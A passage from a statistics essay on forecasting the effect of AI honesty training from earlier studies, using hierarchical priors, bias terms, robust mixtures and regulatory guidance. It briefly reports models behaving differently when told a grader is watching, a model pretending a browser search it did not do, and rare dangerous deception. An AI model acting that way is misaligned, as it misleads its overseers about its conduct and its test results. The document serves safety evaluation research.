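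Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. A model that is told it is in a test may also behave differently from one that works it out. Still, these results are a reason to widen the prior without assuming that every test overstates the intervention's effect.

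### Average effects and rare failures

The average effect in a test mostly reflects common failures. Suppose a training method lowers the share of answers with minor falsehoods from 30% to 15%, but raises the rate of a dangerous kind of deception from 1 to 3 in 100,000 conversations (invented figures). A test with 200 questions per condition would show a log odds ratio of about 0.89 and would almost certainly include no case of the dangerous deception. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take almost 900,000 conversations per condition, while a hundred studies of that size would have 20,000 in total per condition.

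Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. This would not help with failures that arise from a new ability the old conversations never call for. A forecaster should therefore say which failures her prior covers, and she shouldn't use an effect on minor failures as the prior for severe ones without a much larger bias term.

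### Choosing the size of the shared bias

The best source is a comparison of test results with real use. Suppose a company has measured the effects of five earlier interventions in both settings, and the effects in tests exceeded those in use by 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3 (invented figures). These gaps have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecaster would lower her prior mean from 0.79 to 0.59 and set σ at about 0.20. This value is approximate because chance error in the measurements accounts for some of the spread, which is a reason for a smaller σ, while the uncertainty of a mean based on five gaps is a reason for a larger one.

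There seems to be no published set of such pairs for safety interventions. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues give some idea of the size of the error, though they concern rates of misbehaviour. They were off by an average factor of 1.75 (0.56 on a log scale) with recent OpenAI data, and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. Much of this error might cancel when a team compares two conditions, but a σ of 0.20 still doesn't look excessive.

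Some errors are much larger than the average. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

Without data from real use, a forecaster can ask experts to estimate the bias. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues did this in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009) for eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy, which differed in quality and in relevance to current British practice. Adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate about 10% further from zero and almost tripled its variance. In the six-study example, tripling the variance of μ would correspond to a shared bias with a standard deviation of 0.25.

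*Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* describes the procedure for a preventive treatment given to pregnant women:

1. Four assessors with quantitative expertise judged flaws within the studies. Four others, who knew the treatment, judged how well the studies matched the target population.
2. Each group discussed every study using a checklist. They agreed whether each bias could reverse the direction of the effect or only change its size.
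3. Each assessor then privately marked a range that was twice as likely to contain the true bias as not.

For a normal distribution, half the width of such a range is about one standard deviation, so an assessor who marks −0.2 to 0.2 on the log odds scale is proposing a σ of about 0.2. An AI company could ask experimenters about flaws in the tests, and ask the people who monitor its deployed models how well the tests match real use. It should also ask explicitly about errors that all the studies share, because these are easy to miss when judging studies one at a time.

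Some bias adjustments used in medical research deal only with study-specific bias. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one by Spiegelhalter and Best, which gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. Reweighting limits the influence of weak studies, but it assumes that the biases average zero or that someone has already removed them, so an error shared by all the studies stays in the combined estimate.

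Medicine also has large collections of trials that show how much particular flaws matter. *Label-invariant models for the analysis of meta-epidemiological data* (2017) used 1,473 trials from 117 meta-analyses. Trials with inadequate or unclear methods in all three areas examined had odds ratios about 0.84 times those of sounder trials, a difference of 0.17 on the log scale. This is close to the 0.20 in the example, but it comes from comparing weak trials with better ones on the same question, so it doesn't include any error that both groups share. AI safety may also not have enough sound studies to make such a comparison.

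The same problem limits attempts to estimate bias from the studies themselves. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* (Jung and Aloe, 2025) fitted a model with a bias term to 76 studies of classes with two teachers, only two of which had a low risk of bias. The results depended heavily on the prior for how many studies were biased. If every study has the flaw, the estimates determine only the sum of μ and the shared bias. An average estimate of 0.79 fits a true effect of 0.79 with no bias as well as it fits a true effect of 0.49 with a bias of 0.30.

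When there is only one earlier study, bias in that study affects the forecast in the same way as a real difference between the old and new effects. Röver and Friede show that the forecast doesn't change if the forecaster treats the old study as a measurement of the new effect plus an unknown offset with a standard deviation of √2 × τ, which is 0.71 when τ is 0.5. She should check whether her τ already allows for the flaws she is worried about, or she may count them twice.

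### Are these numbers just guesses?

A critic can fairly object that nobody measured the 0.20. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* says that the observed data alone can't supply such values, which usually have to come from outside sources such as validation studies. Without one, the forecaster is relying on judgement.

*Re-interpreting conventional interval estimates taking into account bias and extra-variation* gives the standard reply to the objection that a shared-bias term is a guess. Conventional analyses implicitly set every bias to zero, so leaving the term out is also a guess, and for AI benchmarks zero is one of the hardest values to defend. This reply seems right, but it only justifies including a term, not any particular size for it. Someone who dislikes an intervention could still set σ at 1.0 and make any literature look worthless.

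The safeguard is the same as for the prior on τ, which is to choose σ in advance and report a range. *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model* (2022) takes a similar approach, representing ignorance about the bias with imprecise probabilities instead of a single distribution. For the six studies, before any correction for selective publication, the range might look like this:

| Standard deviation of the shared bias | Predictive standard deviation | Probability that the training makes deception worse |
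|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 3% |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 7% |

If she starts from the prior corrected for selective publication, with a mean of 0.38, a shared bias with σ = 0.20 raises the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.47 and the probability of harm from 19% to 21%. Here σ should cover only the errors that the correction doesn't address.

The model can also help a team decide what to study next. Adding 18 more benchmark studies to the six would lower the predictive standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.38. Instead halving the uncertainty about the shared bias, for example by measuring a few interventions in real use, would lower the standard deviation to 0.37.

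## Updating the prior with a new result

Suppose the team tests honesty training on its new model and gets a log odds ratio of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 (invented, like the six studies). The predictive prior from those studies has a mean of 0.79 and a variance of 0.129, so its weight is 1/0.129, or 7.8. The test's weight is 1/0.20², or 25.

posterior mean = (0.79 × 7.8 + 0.20 × 25) ÷ (7.8 + 25) = 0.34

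posterior standard deviation = √(1 ÷ (7.8 + 25)) = 0.17

The prior gets 24% of the weight. If the model deceives half the time without the training, the team should now expect it to deceive about 42% of the time with the training, compared with 31% based on the prior alone and 45% based on the test alone.

A forecaster who mistakenly used the uncertainty about μ as the prior would give that prior 56% of the weight and get a posterior mean of 0.53, or a deception rate of 37%. She would also be almost certain that the training helps, although the test alone leaves a 16% chance that the training does harm.

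### Which conclusions survive

The mean of 0.79 is probably too high because of selective publication, so the team repeats the update with the mean reduced to 50% and 20% of that value. The posterior standard deviation is 0.17 in every row.

| Prior mean | Posterior mean | Expected deception rate | Probability that the training makes deception worse | Probability of a rate below 35%, before the test | The same, after the test |
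|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.34 | 42% | 3% | 68% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 44% | 8% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.16 | 0.19 | 45% | 14% | 10% | 1% |

The test lets a team that needs the rate to fall below 35% decide without knowing how much of the published effect is real, because the training will probably miss that target even if the whole effect is real.

The conclusion that the training helps at least a little also holds, with a probability between 86% and 97%, but a team that requires 95% can draw it only in the top row. The probability that the rate will fall below 45% is 79% in the top row and 48% in the bottom row, so the team would need a larger test to settle the question.

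The new result also changes how much weight each row should get. An estimate near 0.20 was less likely under the prior centred on 0.79 than under the other two. If the rows start with weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, they end with 9%, 43% and 48%, and the combined posterior has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

All these numbers describe the effect on the tested model, as measured by this kind of test. If the new test shares the old benchmarks' errors, a forecast for real use must also include the shared-bias term. A term of 0.20 raises the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.27.

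To set a prior for the next AI model, the team should add this result to the other six and refit the hierarchical model. That gives a predictive prior with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.35, before any correction for selective publication. Reusing the current AI model's mean of 0.34 and standard deviation of 0.17 would assume that the intervention has the same effect on the next one.

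### When the new result contradicts the prior

Now suppose the test gives −0.40, again with a standard error of 0.20, meaning that the model deceives about 60% of the time after the training instead of 50%. The ordinary update gives a posterior mean of −0.12, so the prior shrinks the apparent harm by more than two thirds.

The forecaster checks how surprising the result is by comparing it with what the prior predicted. Under the prior, a new estimate has a mean of 0.79 and a variance of 0.129 + 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.41. The result of −0.40 is 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a result at least that far away in either direction is only 0.4%. For the earlier result of 0.20, the probability was 15%. This check is known as Box's predictive p-value. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for setting priors, includes it among its measures of *prior-data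 conflict*.

Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, treat conflict between the prior and a new result as a continuum with no natural threshold, since fairly extreme results also occur by chance in small tests. The cause of a surprising result matters more than whether it is called a conflict. The new model may respond differently from the earlier ones, the test may have a bug, or the prior may have been too optimistic from the start. With a prior mean of 0.16, the probability of a result as extreme as −0.40 is 17%, so selective publication in the old studies could account for most of this conflict.

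A normal prior can't react to a conflict. It keeps 24% of the weight whether the estimate is 0.20, −0.40 or −4. In 2014 Schmidli and colleagues proposed a fix that has since become the usual one in drug trials, the *robust mixture prior*. The forecaster blends the predictive prior with a vague one, and Bayes' rule shifts weight to whichever part predicted the new estimate better:

new weight on the predictive prior = *w* × *f*₁ ÷ (*w* × *f*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *f*₂)

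Here *w* is the starting weight, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the heights of the two parts' predictive normal curves at the estimate. Suppose the forecaster puts 80% on the predictive prior and 20% on a vague prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The predictive prior expects an estimate around 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Its curve has a height of 0.0146 at −0.40.
2. The vague prior expects an estimate around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.02. Its curve has a height of 0.362 there.
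3. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.0117 and 0.0724, so the predictive prior keeps 14% of the weight.
4. The posterior mean is −0.12 under the predictive prior and −0.38 under the vague one. The weighted average is −0.35.

The probability that the training makes deception worse is now 94%, compared with 75% without the mixture. The next table shows the same calculation for other results.

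| New estimate | Weight left on the predictive prior | Posterior mean, predictive prior alone | Posterior mean, robust mixture | Posterior mean, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0.00 | 61% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 36% | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| −0.40 | 14% | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| −0.80 | 1% | −0.42 | −0.77 | −0.72 |

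The predictive prior has most of the weight at an estimate of 0.00 but very little at −0.40, only two standard errors away. Holzhauer and Weber consider this switch too abrupt and think the mixture may perform poorly when it is unclear whether a conflict exists. They instead add a random shift to the predictive prior. The shift follows a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so the old studies lose influence gradually.

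The last column of the table uses this prior with a scale of 0.5, which worked well in simulations of event rates in clinical trials. The pull toward the old studies levels off at 0.08, however extreme the new result is. But the prior also has less influence in mild disagreements, for example giving 0.26 instead of 0.31. When Holzhauer and Weber applied several methods to 54 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, with 64 earlier trials as background, the conclusions hardly differed, partly because the 54 trials contained so much data. The choice of method matters more for a team with one small test.

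When the new test conflicts with the earlier studies, both methods favor the new test. That is sensible if the conflict probably arose because the new model differs from the earlier ones. If the cause is more likely a broken grader or a badly implemented training run, they will quickly discard six sound studies because of one faulty result. The forecaster should check the test before she accepts the −0.35.

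### Are the weight and the vague part arbitrary?

The 80% and the standard deviation of 1 did not come from data. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) describes the centre, spread, shape and weight of the vague part as hard to specify. The table below shows the results of changing one choice at a time for the estimate of −0.40.

| Choice | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| As above: 80% weight, vague part with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | −0.35 |
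| 50% weight on the predictive prior | −0.37 |
| 95% weight on the predictive prior | −0.27 |
| Vague part centred on 0.79 | −0.30 |
| Vague part with standard deviation 3 | −0.31 |
| Vague part with standard deviation 10 | −0.23 |
| Vague part with standard deviation 100 | −0.14 |

The last rows show that making the vague part vaguer makes the mixture less robust, which most people would not expect. A prior with a standard deviation of 100 spreads its probability over implausibly large effects and leaves almost none near −0.40. The predictive prior then does better in the comparison, even though it predicted the result badly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. To avoid it, many use a *unit-information prior*, which is only as informative as a single observation. For one question per condition, that means a standard deviation of about 3.

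*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that the forecaster has to choose the weight and the standard deviation together. A weight of 80% with a standard deviation of 1 gives almost the same answer here as a weight of 4% with a standard deviation of 100.

Ratta and colleagues prefer the very wide version with a suitably low weight, partly because the centre of the vague part then hardly matters. They also studied a hypothetical trial that borrowed historical data for its control group. When the historical and new control data were in extreme conflict, a unit-information prior still pulled the control estimate toward the prior's centre. As the true control result moved further above the historical one, the chance of declaring a useless drug effective rose toward 100%.

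Their solution suits someone who designs a trial to meet an error rate, but it makes the weight hard to explain. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), says analysts can interpret the weights as the probability that a data source applies. But Holzhauer and Weber say the weights have no simple interpretation. If 80% and 4% can give the same answer, the regulator's interpretation can't hold in general.

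It does hold if the vague part is a forecast that someone would actually make after learning that the earlier studies were irrelevant. A standard deviation of 1 around zero meets this condition fairly well, since it implies that the training would probably leave the deception rate of the 50% model between 12% and 88%. Nobody believes the forecast implied by a standard deviation of 100. A safety forecaster should therefore first choose the vague part as an honest forecast, and then decide how likely she thinks it is that the earlier studies don't apply.

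In practice, a limit on false positives can determine the weight. Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, discuss a drug whose global trial had included no Chinese patients. China's regulator required a separate trial, and the designers of that trial wanted to borrow from the global results. The scientific evidence supported giving those results a high weight. But to keep the false-positive rate at 20%, the designers had to lower the weight to 30%, which implied that the drug probably worked differently in China. Zhang and colleagues suggest discounting the global data within the informative part of the prior instead, so that the weight can reflect what people believe.

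The critics are right that these choices involve judgement, but in the example, the exact settings of the vague part matter less than whether the prior includes one at all. Reasonable settings put the posterior mean between −0.27 and −0.37, while leaving out the vague part puts it at −0.12.

### Power priors and commensurate priors

A *power prior* discounts the old data by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With normal distributions, this divides the variance of the old estimate by the power. At a power of 0.15, an old study with 100 questions per condition counts as if it had 15 per condition.

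For a single old study, Röver and Friede give the power that matches a hierarchical prior with a known τ:

power = 1 ÷ (1 + 2τ² ÷ *s*²)

The team's original test, with 50 and 27 deceptive answers, had a standard error *s* of 0.30. If τ is 0.5, the matching power is 0.15.

The two priors respond differently to a larger old study. Suppose the original test had used 10,000 questions per condition, which would have lowered its standard error to 0.03. It would count as 1,500 questions under the power prior with the power fixed at 0.15, but only about 18 under the hierarchical prior, because measuring one model more precisely does not reduce the uncertainty about how much the next model differs. A fixed power treats each old question as weaker evidence, whereas τ treats the whole study as evidence about a somewhat different effect. The treatment using τ seems more accurate for safety interventions,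 so a forecaster who uses a power prior should recalculate the power for every study.

A fixed power also can't adjust to the new result, which is why the FDA calls this *static* discounting. A *commensurate prior* is dynamic. It centres the new effect on the old one and treats the size of the difference between them as unknown, so a large observed gap increases the estimated difference and reduces the borrowing. According to Zhang and colleagues, a hierarchical model with one old study implies a commensurate prior in which the difference has a variance of 2τ². But one old study and one new one provide only one gap for estimating the typical difference, so the prior on that difference largely determines how fast the borrowing falls as the gap grows.

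### How a reader can see what the prior contributes

The predictive prior from the six studies carries as much information as about 70 questions per condition, as calculated earlier. This is its *effective sample size*. The new test, with a standard error of 0.20, is equivalent to about 225 questions, so the prior's share of the total is 70 out of 295, the same 24% as in the first calculation. The mistaken prior, based on the uncertainty about μ, would have counted as almost 290 questions, which is more than the new test and should alert a reader to the error.

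With a mixture prior, the prior's contribution depends on the new result. *Meta-Analytic-Predictive (MAP) Priors with shrinkr and beastt*, a software tutorial, gives an example with made-up control groups. Six old studies with 316 patients produce a prior as informative as data from about 48 patients. The tutorial then gives equal weight to this prior and a vague one, and adds a new trial with 70 control patients. The final estimate is as precise as one from 93 patients, so the old studies added the equivalent of only 23 patients, even though they agreed with the new data.

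When the prior conflicts with the new result, its contribution can even be negative. With the estimate of −0.40, the posterior from the robust mixture has a standard deviation of 0.21, slightly more than the 0.20 from the test alone. The team is less certain than it would have been without the six studies, because it now also has to consider whether they apply. This seems right when good evidence conflicts, but a single effective sample size published in advance would not show it. The FDA asks for the effective sample size across the whole range of plausible outcomes, and again after the trial.

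A safety team can make its update easy to check by publishing the prior's mean and standard deviation, the new estimate and its standard error, and the posterior under several priors. Readers who doubt the 0.79 can then substitute another value and redo the calculation in a minute.

### What regulators ask of borrowed evidence

Drug regulators have dealt with these problems for longer than AI developers have. The FDA issued its nonbinding guidance in January 2026 for trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective. The FDA asks for the most justification when a company uses an informative prior. The guidance was still a draft when *bayprior* appeared in September.

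Before the trial, the company should fix the prior and the rules for selecting its sources, in some cases before it knows the results it will borrow. It should list the sources it used and excluded, with reasons, and show that it did not pick only the favourable studies. It should simulate what happens if the prior is wrong, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. After the trial, it should report how much the data conflicted with the prior and what the results would have been with more or less borrowing.

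Borrowing adult results for trials in children is the closest parallel to borrowing results from old AI models. The FDA notes that adult results, given full weight, would often meet the criterion for success on their own and overwhelm the children's results. It considers a wider prior centred on the adult benefit more reasonable. A safety developer could make the same mistake by giving full weight to results from its previous model.

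The draft also says that a company may sometimes borrow without keeping the usual limit on false positives, if the FDA agrees. An informative prior normally raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the safety team approves the training when the posterior probability of a benefit is above 97.5%. With a flat prior, the team would approve a useless method 2.5% of the time. With the predictive prior and a standard error of 0.20, an estimate of just over 0.20 is enough for approval, so the team would approve a useless method 15% of the time.

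The FDA advises against using this increase to measure how much a prior contributes, partly because someone who believes the prior doesn't expect the effect to be zero. That reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't help if the prior is wrong, so a safety team that may be relying on inflated published effects should know about the 15% before it agrees to the rule. Practice is also more cautious than the draft requires. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that most successful Bayesian submissions so far kept the conventional control of false positives. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes borrowing as feasible only with safeguards.

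Borrowing from earlier data in a main analysis has a precedent. REBYOTA, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, won approval in 2022 after a phase 3 trial whose primary analysis formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. Six studies of honesty training by different teams on different models need a wider prior, because they are much less alike than two trials of one product for one disease.

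### When the developer chose to announce the result

New results often come from the model's developer. Suppose a developer announces a log odds ratio of 0.50 for honesty training, with a standard error of 0.20, and would not have announced the result if Z had been below 1.96. The forecaster starts from the prior with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The right update depends on how many times the developer tried to get such a result.

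If the announced result came from a single test, the ordinary update is correct and gives 0.48. A measurement of 0.50 always leads to an announcement, so the filter doesn't change how likely the forecaster's observation is under each possible true effect. The update does require a prior that covers everything people try, including unpublished failures, so the correction for selective publication has to come first.

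Because of the filter, the lack of an announcement is also evidence. If the forecaster knew that the developer had tested the training and had announced nothing, she should lower her expected effect from 0.40 to about 0.15.

The situation is different if the developer repeated the test with new prompts or new random seeds until a result passed. Then even a useless method would have led to an announcement eventually, and the forecaster needs a selection likelihood:

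likelihood = normal density of the estimate ÷ chance that a single test passes, given the true effect

That chance is 2.5% for a true effect of zero, 32% for 0.30 and 85% for 0.60, so dividing by it makes small effects more plausible. The posterior mean falls from 0.48 to 0.27, the standard deviation rises from 0.17 to 0.26, and the probability that the training makes deception worse rises from 0.3% to about 15%. Outsiders rarely know how many times a developer ran the experiment, so they should calculate the posterior with and without this correction. A developer who wants to justify the higher estimate can publish a log of all its runs.

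When the forecaster re-estimates μ and τ from the six studies and the announced result, the announced result belongs in the selection model with the other published results. This applies even if the developer ran only one test, because an average of announced results is still too high.

She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A developer may describe one test in an announcement, a technical report and a conference paper. If she treated two descriptions of the 0.20 result as separate tests, the posterior mean would fall from 0.34 to 0.28 and its standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.13. Readers can also count the prior twice. If the team published only its posterior of 0.34, a reader who combined it with the same six studies would get 0.43.

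### A real update: pay transparency

Double counting is a concern in Ganong and colleagues' analysis of the British pay-transparency law. They shrank the law's estimated effect on the gender pay gap from −18.8% to −14.9%, using a prior based on four studies with an average of −11.6% and a τ of 7.6 points. The new study was one of those four, so its estimate helped set the prior used to shrink it.

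This does not distort the mean. If τ stays at 7.6, the other three studies alone give a predictive prior with a mean of −10.0% and a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Updating it with −18.8%, which has a standard error of 8.1 points, again gives −14.9%. The results match because updating a predictive prior is equivalent to analysing the old and new studies together. Treating the four-study average as a prior and then adding the British study again as if it were new would count that study twice and give −15.5%.

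Ganong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.5 points, calculated as if the average effect were known exactly. Building the prior from the other three studies and including the uncertainty about their average raises the standard deviation to 6.1 points.

The estimate of τ also used the new study. Estimating τ by the same method from only the other three studies gives 9.6 points instead of 7.6. This wider prior has less influence on the posterior, which now has a mean of −16.2% and a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The 95% interval is about −29% to −3%, compared with −26% to −4% for the published version. Either way, the law probably narrowed the pay gap, though none of these figures is corrected for selective publication.

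## Checking whether the prior predicts well

A prior with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.36 can turn out to be wrong, so the forecaster should test it before a decision depends on it. Nobody observes true effects, so she has to test it against estimates, which also contain chance error. Her forecast for an estimate is therefore wider than the prior:

variance of the forecast = variance of the predictive prior + (standard error of the new study)²

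### Leaving out one study at a time

The easiest test needs no new data. The forecaster removes one study, fits the hierarchical model to the others, and compares the model's forecast for the removed study with that study's actual estimate. Then she puts the study back and removes the next. *Measuring the statistical validity of summary meta‐analysis and meta‐regression results* describes this procedure for medicine, where *k* independent studies give *k* separate checks. She has to re-estimate τ each time, or the removed study will still influence its own forecast.

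The table shows the results for the six invented studies, using the DerSimonian-Laird method.

| Study left out | τ from the other five | Forecast | Standard deviation of the forecast | Actual estimate | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.40 | +1.1 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.10 | +0.7 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.90 | +0.3 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.6 |
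| E | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −2.6 |
| F | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 1.30 | +1.0 |

The forecasts are reasonable except the one for Study E, the most precise of the six studies. Leaving that study out lowers τ from 0.31 to 0.07 and raises the mean to 0.87. Study E's estimate of 0.30 is 2.6 standard deviations below the resulting forecast, and a miss that large in either direction should happen less than 1% of the time.

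A forecaster who had only the other five studies would have made a confident prediction, because the method estimates τ as close to zero from them. Their estimates run from 0.60 to 1.40, but their standard errors are 0.20 to 0.50, so chance alone could produce that range. The near-zero estimate of τ is weak evidence that the true effects agree, because five studies of these sizes would look this similar about 30% of the time even if τ were 0.31.

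Using the half-normal prior of scale 0.5 for τ helps a lot here. The same five studies then give a forecast of 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The probability of an estimate as low as 0.30 rises from 0.4% to about 4%, and the 95% interval includes 0.30.

The four least precise studies reported effects above their forecasts, and the two most precise reported effects below theirs, which again points to selective publication.

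If several studies share a team or a benchmark, the forecaster should leave them all out together. She can also use only earlier studies to predict later ones, which is closer to her real task. Suppose, as in the example of drift, that A, B, C and F came before D and E. The four early studies give a forecast of 1.07 and a τ of zero. Study D is 1.7 standard deviations below that forecast, and Study E is 3.3 below. The ordinary test made the decline look milder because it used each late study to help predict the other.

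### Counting how often the intervals are right

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability. In the table, the 95% intervals contain five of the six estimates and the 50% intervals contain three. Neither count is a concern, because 50% intervals should contain about three of six outcomes, and even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would miss at least one of six independent outcomes about a quarter of the time.

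Measured coverage is more precise with more outcomes. For 80% intervals, its standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 outcomes and 4 with 100. A safety team is unlikely to get 100 results for one intervention, so it should pool the checks across all the interventions it forecasts.

Statisticians can simulate as many outcomes as they like. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018) found that a widely used interval, which treats a point estimate of τ as exact, can be unreliable when there are few studies. Their own method, based on simulated resampling, had coverage close to the stated level. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) reports a similar problem with conventional intervals for the average effect, including the DerSimonian-Laird interval. With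 few studies, these intervals contained the true average much too rarely.

Good coverage isn't enough, though. A forecaster can get it with intervals so wide that they don't help anyone decide anything.

### Scoring the whole distribution

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a single number. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the distribution she really believes. The most common proper rule for a forecast like this one is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the height of the forecast's probability curve at the outcome. For a normal forecast it is:

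log score = −ln(standard deviation) − (distance in standard deviations)² ÷ 2 − 0.92

Higher scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4 around her predicted mean. If she reports 0.4, her expected score is −0.50. Her expected score falls to −1.31 if she overstates her certainty by reporting 0.2, and to −0.82 if she understates it by reporting 0.8.

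The next table compares three priors on the six studies. The predictive prior is refitted for each study with that study left out. The mistaken prior includes the uncertainty about μ but leaves out τ. The vague prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Prior | Log score for Study E | Sum for the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | −2.9 | −3.1 | −6.0 |
| Mistaken, without τ | −3.2 | −2.5 | −5.7 |
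| Vague | −1.0 | −7.5 | −8.5 |

The predictive prior beats the vague one by 2.5, so it made the six results about 12 times as likely. But the mistaken prior has a slightly better total than the predictive prior, because the other five estimates happened to fall near their forecasts, where a narrow forecast scores better. This lead is small enough to be luck. If the predictive prior from all six studies is right, it would take about 20 new studies with standard errors of 0.25 for the results to favour it over the mistaken one by 25 to 1, on average. Six studies are too few to tell from the scores which of the two is better, so a forecaster has to rely on the argument for including τ.

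The log score severely penalizes a forecast that gave the outcome almost no probability. The *continuous ranked probability score* is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes such forecasts less. It is in the same units as the effect, and lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error. For Study E, the predictive prior scores 0.45, and a single-number forecast of 0.87 scores 0.57.

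### Recording forecasts before the results

In a leave-one-out test, the forecaster has usually seen all the results before she chooses the model, the prior on τ and the correction for selective publication. She can, even unconsciously, make choices that improve her score on the test. To prevent this, she can record her forecast before anyone runs the new study. The record should contain the definition of the effect, the full forecast distribution, the scoring rule and the date.

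She can record several rival priors at once. Suppose the team had done this before the test that gave 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. The uncorrected prior, with mean 0.79, would have scored −1.06. The prior corrected for selective publication, with mean 0.38 and standard deviation 0.43, would have scored −0.24 (treating it as normal). So the result was 2.3 times as likely under the corrected prior, and if the team had started with equal confidence in the two, it should now give the corrected one a probability of 69%. One test provides only modest evidence, but the evidence accumulates over further tests.

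### Published studies are a biased test

A forecast can score well on the next published study by matching publication bias rather than the true effect. In the earlier example, the true effect is 0.30, the standard errors are 0.25, and teams publish only significant benefits, so the published results average 0.63. A forecaster who predicts 0.63 will have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of only 0.12 on the next published study, while one who correctly predicts 0.30 will have an error of 0.35. If teams reported every result, the error would be 0.41 for the forecast of 0.63 and 0.25 for the forecast of 0.30.

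Leave-one-out tests on a published literature have the same flaw, since the study left out went through the same filter as the rest. Adding more studies that passed through that filter won't help. The forecaster needs an unselected sample, such as a log of every test her team runs, including those it abandons or never writes up.

### AI forecasts against meta-analysis

A meta-analytic prior should also predict better than easier methods, such as asking a language model. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked the models to predict the effects. Each model forecast only results that first became public after its training cutoff, and none could search the web. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed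 them. Screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, also the newest of the six forecasting models, was eligible for 862 of them, from 21 papers released since May 2026.

For comparison, Vivalt used a collection of older studies in development economics. It contained 47 combinations of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, each with at least three papers. For each combination, she left out one paper at a time and predicted its result from a random-effects meta-analysis of the others. The errors are in standard deviations of the outcome.

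| Forecast | Tested on | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 recent papers | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other recent papers | Same papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Leave-one-out meta-analysis | 47 older combinations | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The AI's median error is a little over half that of the meta-analysis, but the AI forecast recent studies and the meta-analysis forecast older ones. The older effects were larger, so the errors could be larger too. When Vivalt rescaled the older effects to the size of the recent ones, the mean squared error of the meta-analysis fell from 0.095 to 0.035. The AI's was still lower, at 0.021, but chance could explain the remaining gap (p = 0.12). On the larger set of papers released since February, the gap after rescaling was statistically significant for four of the five models.

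The meta-analysis was also a fairly weak baseline. Some of its forecasts rested on only two earlier papers, and it used no information about the new study beyond its category, while the AI was given the full plan. A meta-regression could use some of that information. Vivalt calculates that study features would have to explain at least 40% of τ² for the rescaled meta-analysis to match GPT-6 Astra. In the older data, the best single feature typically explained about 10%. So the AI probably predicts better than a plain average of earlier studies, but only a test on the same studies could show by how much.

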